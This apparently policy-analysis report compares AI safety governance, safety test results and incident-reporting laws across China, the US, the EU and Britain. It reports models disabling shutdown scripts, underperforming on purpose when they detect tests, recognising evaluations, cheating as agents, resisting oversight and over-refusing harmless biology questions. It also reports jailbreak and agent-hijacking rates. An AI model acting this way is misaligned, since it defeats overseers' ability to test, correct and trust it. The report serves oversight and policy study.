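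- *Shanghai AI Laboratory* does research, tests models and builds its own.

The same people often work across these bodies. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. This gives the group considerable technical knowledge, but it also puts the head of a laboratory that builds models in charge of drafting safety standards for them.

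At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. Four days later, TC260 published more immediate priorities, such as protecting personal data, making chatbots with human-like personalities safer, and setting standards for agents. A 90-page TC260 study of agents, described in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, identified 11 threats. It dealt mostly with problems like data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also included ways to limit an agent's autonomy and intervene in its work.

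CAICT's plans have also gone further than its published tests. In 2025 its published results narrowed to false answers and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it added deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, so including a risk in the benchmark doesn't mean CAICT has tested any models for it.

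### How China's pre-release review works

China's mandatory review is based on rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot open to the Chinese public. A developer first assesses its service against TC260's standard, using its own staff or an outside evaluator. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, whose officials can put their own questions to the model. The national office makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public list, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

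TC260's 2024 version of the standard sets numerical pass marks. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the developer's bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. A third set contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

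The standard's list of 31 risks makes it possible to estimate how much of the review is political:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating individual rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive uses | 2 | 20 | 40 |

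These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the bank must contain at least 2,000. In a bank of that size, the developer chooses how to distribute the other 870, so the first group can make up between 20 and 64 percent of the questions. The group covers pornography, violence and terrorism as well as narrowly political content. The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with biological weapons.

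The written standard probably understates how much the tests emphasize politics in practice. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were asking models from ByteDance, Moonshot and other companies large numbers of questions, many of them about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. A company whose model fails a question about Xi is also likely to be in more trouble than one whose model gives poor advice about a contract, though both count as one wrong answer.

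China's review can keep a service off the domestic market, a legal power that neither the American nor the British body has in its own country. But it covers only services offered to the Chinese public, not research or use inside a company. It also doesn't clearly apply to a developer that uploads a model's weights to a foreign website, though such a release may create the greatest risk for other countries.

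### Control against speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, offers an explanation for this emphasis on politics. She argues that people in the American debate weigh speed against safety, disagreeing about how fast developers should advance when nobody can fully test or secure their models. The Chinese authorities, she writes, weigh speed against control, and their immediate concern is whether the spread of AI will weaken the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order.

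Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen described six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, and more Chinese technology, but not slower development.

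Lee also finds the division in China's bureaucracy. The security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration favour control. The ministries responsible for planning and industry favour speed, and aim for more than 70 percent adoption of new devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. People who worry mainly about frontier risks have support in universities, in Shanghai AI Laboratory and to some extent in the science ministry, but much less institutional power. Lee admits that the categories overlap. For example, the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

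Some Chinese leaders reject the idea that they must choose between AI safety and faster development. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The comparison doesn't address a model so dangerous that work on it would have to stop.

The main evidence against Lee's account is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September. One of its five principles is preventing loss of control, and it calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It warns that models may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or performed worse on purpose when they detected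 a test. The preface says AI systems may improve themselves faster than people can predict or manage.

These passages closely resemble the concerns of American and British safety researchers. They also come from the control side of Lee's divide, since TC260 wrote the framework under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing worry about loss of control in the framework's previous version, from September 2025.

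Other parts of the framework fit Lee's argument better. It calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and it proposes regulatory sandboxes in which companies can try new technology and make mistakes. Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips, which shows how broadly *anquan* can be used.

The framework is also not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a China Daily interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. That gives companies a reason to read it, but it is much weaker than the requirement to pass the pre-release review. Legislators added a clause on AI to China's Cybersecurity Law in 2025. AI Safety in China interpreted this as a sign of continued attention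 to the subject, but the clause does not require tests for loss of control.

Official opinion also varies on how urgent these dangers are. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged late in 2025 that highly advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The more detailed warnings in Framework 3.0 may mean that views have changed since then, or only that different experts wrote them.

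Lee's argument therefore describes China's binding rules well, but its expert advice less well. TC260 could bring the rules closer to the advice by adding some of the behaviour covered in Framework 3.0 to the standard for the pre-release review, with questions and pass marks. That would be much stronger evidence of a change in Beijing's approach than another version of the framework.

Her description of the American debate as safety against speed is fair for researchers and companies, but less so for the government. The June order presents advanced AI mainly as a source of national strength and a cybersecurity problem. The White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because that would be "government overreach" and would chill free speech and innovation. The US government, too, has concentrated on the danger that most directly concerns its security agencies.

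### Legal power and technical expertise

The European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies as well as European ones. American developers are the most important targets of the AI Office's powers, and they would lose a market of about 450 million people if they refused to comply. Britain has a frontier developer in London and an expert testing institute, but no law requires the developer to let the institute test its models.

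The EU has limited power to examine and control AI models. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. If a California company uses a powerful model only internally, or releases it outside the EU first, the AI Office may be unable to examine it lawfully. An order to withdraw an open model does little once people have downloaded it. A large fine on an American company could also start a trade dispute, since Trump has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

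The EU had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 1 June 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had reached an access agreement with the company, PPC Land reported. The Commission couldn't yet use its enforcement powers, so the case doesn't show that a formal demand would fail today. But a company can still keep a model like Mythos out of the European market, and the Commission would then have to negotiate for access again.

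The second common claim is that the United States has the expertise to test models, but developers have no duty to submit them. The part about duty is correct in federal law, since no statute requires a developer to let the government test a model before release. In practice, a company may still see refusing a voluntary test as risky after what happened to Anthropic. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

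"Expertise without a duty to submit" now describes Britain better than the United States, where the part about expertise is less certain. Most of America's experts on frontier models work for the companies that make them. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks but shares little of that knowledge, and the civilian center is small and has stopped publishing.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. Both companies stand to gain, because they can afford testing more easily than smaller rivals, and passing a government test might protect their reputations if something later went wrong. Their self-interest makes it important to look closely at who writes the tests, but it doesn't justify leaving testing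 voluntary.

Requiring companies to submit models for testing would still achieve little without a body able to test them. If Congress made testing mandatory but left CAISI with $10 million, the center might have to choose between delaying every release and approving models after a quick check. China already makes companies submit their services for review, and CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have staff who know how to test for more than politically offensive content. Beijing could add their tests for weapons knowledge and deception to the existing review without creating a new institution or passing a new law.

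## How models from each region perform on safety tests

Tests are the most direct evidence of whether a country's safety capacity is making its models safer. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can write software that breaks into a computer. Others measure safeguards, or how often a model refuses dangerous requests, including when a user tries to get round the refusal (jailbreaking). A third kind measures how a model behaves on its own initiative, such as whether an agent cheats at a task. Safeguards matter only if a model has dangerous abilities, and a very capable model may do great damage even if it refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests.

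### Refusing dangerous requests

Early results for Chinese models were very poor. In early 2025, researchers at the American company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and it complied with all of them, according to Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an F in Safety From Researchers*. In September, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also twelve times as likely as those running on American models to be hijacked, meaning that they obeyed malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their working material.

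Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu was much harder to misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyberattack requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, with or without a jailbreak. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also resisted tailored attacks better than other open-weight models did, though not as well as closed American models. DeepSeek and Zhipu are different companies, so these results don't show how much either one improved.

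GLM-5.2 did worse when the malicious purpose was less obvious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on a software flaw, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

The biology result gives a rough minimum for China's safety lag behind the United States. The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests included Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months old when GLM-5.2 came out. If GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than Opus 4.6 did, China's lag on this safeguard was at least four months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. To learn whether the safety lag was longer than six months, CAISI would have to ask older American models the same questions until it found one that answered as many as GLM-5.2.

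A model's failure to refuse harmful requests matters more when the model is more capable. The table shows CAISI's results on two tests of cyberattack skill. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. CTF Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57% | 66% |
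| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 21% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 32% (estimated) |

Lack of skill therefore limited GLM-5.2's help with exploits more than its safeguards did. This reduces the danger for now, but a later Chinese model with the same safeguards and Mythos Preview's skill would be far more dangerous.

### Differences within each country

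National averages hide large differences between companies. In July 2026 the American research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four American models under identical conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards held on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but failed on Google's and xAI's.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows a similar spread. Gray Swan, an American company, runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In its November 2026 contest, 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both made by American companies.

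Chinese models also differ from one another. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that an old, well-known jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Low rates per attempt can also mislead. In Gray Swan's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.9 percent chance of giving way to a single attempt to get help with biological weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

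1 − (1 − 0.029)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.77

Real attempts are not independent, because someone who fails with one approach may fail with similar ones, and a company can close the account of a person who keeps trying. But a safeguard that looks nearly perfect against a single attempt may still fail against an attacker who makes many attempts.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tries to put capability and safeguards on one scale. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each area of risk, then combines them into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. A simplified formula with that property is

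risk = C × (1 − S / 100)

where C is the capability score and S is the safety score, both out of 100. Concordia AI's own calculation may weight the two scores differently, but the simple version shows how such an index behaves. A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90 gets a risk of 8. A much weaker model, with a capability of 30 and a safety score of 60, gets 12, so the stronger model counts as less risky.

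That ranking depends on the safeguards staying in place. If both models have open weights and someone removes their safeguards completely, S falls to zero and each model's risk equals its capability score, which is 80 for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. A combined index can therefore mislead readers about open models unless they can also see the capability score.

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, compared models from 15 developers on the risks of cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell for cyberattack,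 biology and chemistry. The index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology and for xAI's Grok in loss of control.

These results don't divide neatly by country either, although the two consistently safest model families were American. They were also the only families that always scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak. Across all developers, only 40 percent of models scored above 80.

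The models' measured safety depended on the benchmark. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the prompts, compared with 15 percent of models on another set. A government that required a refusal rate above 80 percent would have passed more than twice as many models using the first set as using the second.

### Misuse and loss of control

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that, in the platform's results, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety scores for loss of control stagnated. The improvement in misuse safeguards fits CAISI's results for GLM-5.2.

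One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can write thousands of requests for help with weapons, reward the model for declining them, and usually tell whether it did. Loss of control is harder to turn into examples, because it concerns what a model does over a long task when nobody has told it to misbehave.

Evidence on DeepSeek's safety is mixed. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that tests by the Chinese group Fangcun AI found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but still some resistance to human oversight.

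American models differ widely in how often they cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks, a behaviour that Gray Swan measures and groups with loss of control. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Two Google models released six days apart, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8 percent and 18.6 percent. OpenAI's low rate shows that developers can make agents that rarely cheat in tests, even if progress on loss of control as a whole is slow.

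In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Misuse safeguards had improved, but risk can still rise if capability grows faster. In the simple formula, risk rises from 8 to 20 when a model's capability goes from 20 to 80 and its safety score goes from 60 to 75. Some of the increase may also come from a change of method, since Concordia AI had just launched version 2.0 of the platform.

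### Yellow lines and red lines

An index ranks models by risk but doesn't define how much risk is too much. Shanghai AI Laboratory instead used fixed thresholds, called yellow and red lines, to test 18 models (eight Chinese, nine American and one European) in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

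No model crossed a red line in any area to which the laboratory applied the zones:

| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most |

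The exceptions for self-replication and deception were all reasoning models, which both American and Chinese companies were already making. The laboratory also found that newer models tended to score lower for safety on cyberattack and persuasion.

The strongest models the laboratory tested were far weaker than the ones CAISI tested a year later, so the all-green result for cyberattack doesn't show that Mythos Preview is safe in that area. In February 2026, the laboratory published a second *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which also proposes ways to reduce the risks.

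CAICT's evaluation, which appeared in the same month as the Shanghai study, was less favourable to Chinese models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, placing one in the lowest category, "controllable risk", three in low risk, nine in medium and two in high. Almost three-quarters were therefore medium or high risk, whereas the Shanghai laboratory found nothing in DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models that required a halt.

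CAICT's "high risk" label and the Shanghai study's "green" label don't necessarily conflict. CAICT's detailed tests covered models that write code, and its "high risk" need not mean a risk of catastrophe. The Shanghai study set its red lines at intolerable outcomes, and a model could stay well below those lines while still writing insecure software.

ChinAI also reports CAICT's finding that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT didn't name, tripled under attack. The increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because tripling could mean a rise from 1 to 3 percent or from 30 to 90 percent.

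### DeepSeek's model in late 2026

The most detailed recent test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). It compares the model with DeepSeek's April version, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

DeepSeek's model had less dangerous capabilities than both the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, including on helping with laboratory problems. Its safety had improved substantially since April, but it was still clearly more willing than the other models to persuade people on harmful topics.

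Under the policy that DeepSeek published a week later, the capability results would place this model in the lowest tier, L1, in every area, so its weights wouldn't need the ethics committee's approval.

When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. The provider's guardrails raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With these guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

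### European models

European models appear in few of these tests. The Shanghai study included one, Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model released in March 2025. It scored 47.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.8 percent. A small model may stay in the green zone for cyberattack because it is bad at cyberattack. The result is therefore little evidence of Mistral's skill at making a powerful model safe, and no evidence about its newer models.

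The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent but less direct evidence, because it grades companies rather than reporting results from a single test. One of its six areas, "current harms", includes results on safety benchmarks. In that area, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Zhipu and Alibaba a C-, DeepSeek and Meta a D-, and Mistral and xAI an F. Mistral was therefore behind all three Chinese companies.

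The same grades suggest that the two higher-scoring Chinese companies are better at making models behave safely than at documenting the risks, and that published documents alone would understate their safety work. Zhipu and Alibaba both got an F for risk assessment, compared with Meta's D+, but both did better than Meta on current harms.

If Google DeepMind counts as British, Europe has a model near the frontier, Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's tests, 5.7 percent of attempts to get its help with chemical weapons succeeded, as did 6.2 percent of attempts involving biological weapons. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released a day earlier, were 1.4 and 2.9 percent, so attempts on Gemini succeeded about two to four times as often. Europe also has a French company, but its latest models have hardly appeared in published tests of catastrophic risk.

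### Hosted services and bare weights

CAISI tested the safeguards of Chinese and American models under different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It tested the American models through their companies' online services, with any usual filters switched on. CAISI acknowledged that testing Zhipu's and DeepSeek's own services might have given different results.

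In Concordia AI's November tests, guardrails improved the results of DeepSeek's model under attack by 18 to 47 points, which may be enough to account for much of the gap between a Chinese model and an American one. CAISI's method therefore can't show whether American developers are better than Chinese developers at training models to refuse harmful requests.

The method is still a fair test of what an attacker can get. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but the public version of GPT-5.5 always has OpenAI's filters switched on. Comparing the unfiltered Chinese model with the filtered American one is right for a government worried about misuse, but not for a study of who is better at safety training.

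Comparing the training itself requires testing American models with their filters off. SecureBio, an American pandemic-prevention group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests on one biology benchmark when OpenAI turned off the service's filters, though every version refused with the filters on. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request on that benchmark even with the filters off.

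American models can score well on at least some subjects because of filters rather than training. OpenAI was able to fix the fault before release because an outside group had looked for it.

A hosted service can also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most scores stayed steady during October, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to 57 percent in early November. Scores for hosted models can therefore go out of date quickly, while a downloaded copy stays the same unless someone alters it.

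The Anthropic result also shows that a model can score well on a test that counts only refusals of dangerous biology questions even if it declines most harmless ones too. Such a model is of little use to a biologist. A country whose models refuse more is therefore not necessarily better at safety, because its models must also be able to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

### Who runs the test, and in which language

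Governments and companies have an interest in the results. According to TechRepublic, CAISI conducted its 2025 evaluation to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal testing of frontier models from China. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation, but the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. A company could still decline to rehire a critical tester. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models but included none of its own among the 18 it tested.

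Results are most convincing when they run against the tester's likely bias. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, found in 2025 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the lowest risk. CAISI, an American government body, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 completely resisted known hijacking attacks. Testers in both countries agree that the best American models have stronger safeguards than most Chinese ones, so bias is unlikely to explain that finding.

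Bias is more likely in the choice of what counts as a fault. CAISI's 2025 evaluation counted political censorship in DeepSeek's models as a fault, and found that it was built into the weights rather than added by a filter on the service. A Chinese regulator could fail a model that didn't censor those answers. Censorship results belong in a separate column from results on weapons and loss of control, where Chinese and American testers want much the same thing.

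Outside researchers also have unequal access to models from each region. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No similar outside study of unreleased Chinese or French models appears to exist, so the public evidence covers American models at an earlier stage, when developers can still fix faults.

Language could also distort the comparison. A model whose safety examples are mostly in Chinese may refuse a dangerous request in Chinese but answer it in English, and an American model may do the reverse. The Next Web notes that most testing methods were developed around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 doesn't break down its safeguard results by language. A fair comparison would put the same requests to every model in Chinese, English and at least one other European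 language, and publish the results for each language separately. French is important for testing Mistral's models, but they also need to be safe for people who use them in German or Polish.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is in a test may behave differently from how it would in use. Neo Research measured this with a version of a test that Anthropic developed, which puts models in fictional situations where they might misbehave. The Next Web gives these rates of recognising the test and responding to it:

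| Model | Developer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning rather than better behaviour. If they are right, recognition will become more common in Chinese models as they improve. Concordia AI has already found frequent recognition in DeepSeek's August model on some loss-of-control benchmarks, and warned readers to treat those results with caution.

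This problem casts more doubt on good scores for American models than on equally good scores for weaker Chinese ones. If Claude recognises four in five tests as tests, its good behaviour may partly reflect that recognition. But a model that recognises a situation as fictional might instead behave badly because nothing is at stake, and its score would then make it look more dangerous than it is.

Models' ability to recognise tests probably distorts misuse results less than loss-of-control results. A request for help with a weapon looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or an attacker, so a model that refuses one should usually refuse the other. Tests for loss of control need a believable situation in which misbehaviour would benefit the model, and capable models are good at detecting artificial ones. The finding that misuse safeguards have improved is therefore more reliable than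 any ranking of countries on loss of control. Testers could make such rankings more useful by publishing how often each model recognised the test alongside its score, and by reporting separately how it behaved in runs where it showed no sign of recognising the test.

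## How AI incidents are reported and learned from

A model can pass every test before release and still fail in use, especially if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Countries therefore also depend on learning from incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes harm. That takes five steps:

1. Someone notices a failure and connects it to an AI system.
2. That person or company reports it to an authority.
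3. The authority sorts the report, judging how serious it is and whether it fits a pattern.
4. The authority warns others who could meet the same fault.
5. Developers and users change what they do.

If any step fails, the later ones don't happen. Suppose an agent in a hospital deletes patient records because it obeyed instructions hidden in a web page. If the hospital blames its own staff, nobody reports the agent. If the developer does report it but the authority keeps the report secret, other hospitals will keep using the faulty agent.

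### Noticing a failure

A company can search the logs on its own servers for signs of trouble, but it can't search logs on other people's computers. China is weakest at this step because most of its models are open, so their developers must rely on users and cloud providers to report failures.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced models, signatories look for incidents in police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users and client businesses how to report a problem. They must start keeping records before anything goes wrong, since the evidence may otherwise be lost by the time they hear of an incident.

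California accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. State law also protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter warned in 2025 that European protection for such employees had gaps and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office. The Commission opened one that November.

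### Who must report what

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; infringed rights | National authority, or the AI Office if one company made both model and system | 2 to 15 days | Mainly set by national law |
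| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Developer | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
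| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | Incidents graded "significant" or worse | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, its supervisor and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law and related laws |
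| China, AI emergency-response standard | AI service providers | Harmful content, data breaches, cyberattacks | Regulators | As the cybersecurity measures require | None of its own |
| China, generative AI rules | AI service providers | Illegal content | "Relevant" authorities | Promptly | Warnings, correction orders, suspension |
| United Kingdom, data protection law | Organisations holding personal data | Data breaches that put people at risk | Data protection regulator | 72 hours | Up to £8.7 million or 2% of turnover |

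The EU has separate incident-reporting duties for AI systems and for the models inside them. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems report incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. AI CERTs, which trains and certifies AI professionals, lists the deadlines as two days for disrupted infrastructure or widespread infringements, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious outcomes. Article 73 will apply to few systems until the rules for high-risk uses begin, and the Commission proposed postponing those rules.

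In July 2026 the EU changed where some AI incident reports go. A company that made both an AI system and its underlying model now reports to the AI Office in most cases, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office must then promptly inform the national authority where the provider is based. This should make patterns easier to spot, because one office will receive reports that could otherwise have gone to 27 countries.

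The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. The Code sets fixed deadlines. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage and infringed rights, but doesn't mention the theft of a model. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, which signatories must report within five days. A developer that hasn't signed could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a theft until the stolen model causes one of the harms in the Act's definition. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code.

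California's definition is narrower still. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model evading control.
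- Developers or users lose control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be reported before anyone is harmed. A narrow definition spares the state many trivial reports, but it also leaves out most near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The EU's Code asks for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. None of these rules requires a company to report a near miss on its own, except for deception of the fourth kind in the two American states and serious security breaches under the EU's Code.

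New York copied California's definition of an incident but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by investigating slowly. The act's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk a fine of $1 million in California and up to $600 million in the EU.

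China's deadlines are by far the shortest. The Cyberspace Administration's incident-reporting measures took effect in November 2025 and apply to network operators in general, including AI companies. They allow lighter treatment for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, which gives companies a reason to report. The AI emergency-response standard, which TC260 published in September 2025, covers how AI providers should prepare for, classify and contain incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the standard mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and omits loss of control.

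Britain has no general requirement to report AI incidents. Developers must report leaks of personal data, and makers of medical devices have their own reporting duties, but neither rule would cover a model that deceived its developer. The AI Security Institute's arrangements are voluntary, so they don't require a report either.

### Washington's efforts to override state law

No federal law requires AI developers to report these incidents, so any duty to report them comes from state law. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. Days later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review. She signed its final version on 27 March 2026. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the law as in tension with Trump's push for a single national standard. But an executive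 order can't repeal a state law, and only Congress or the courts can remove these duties.

Congress has considered doing so. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both were still drafts. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

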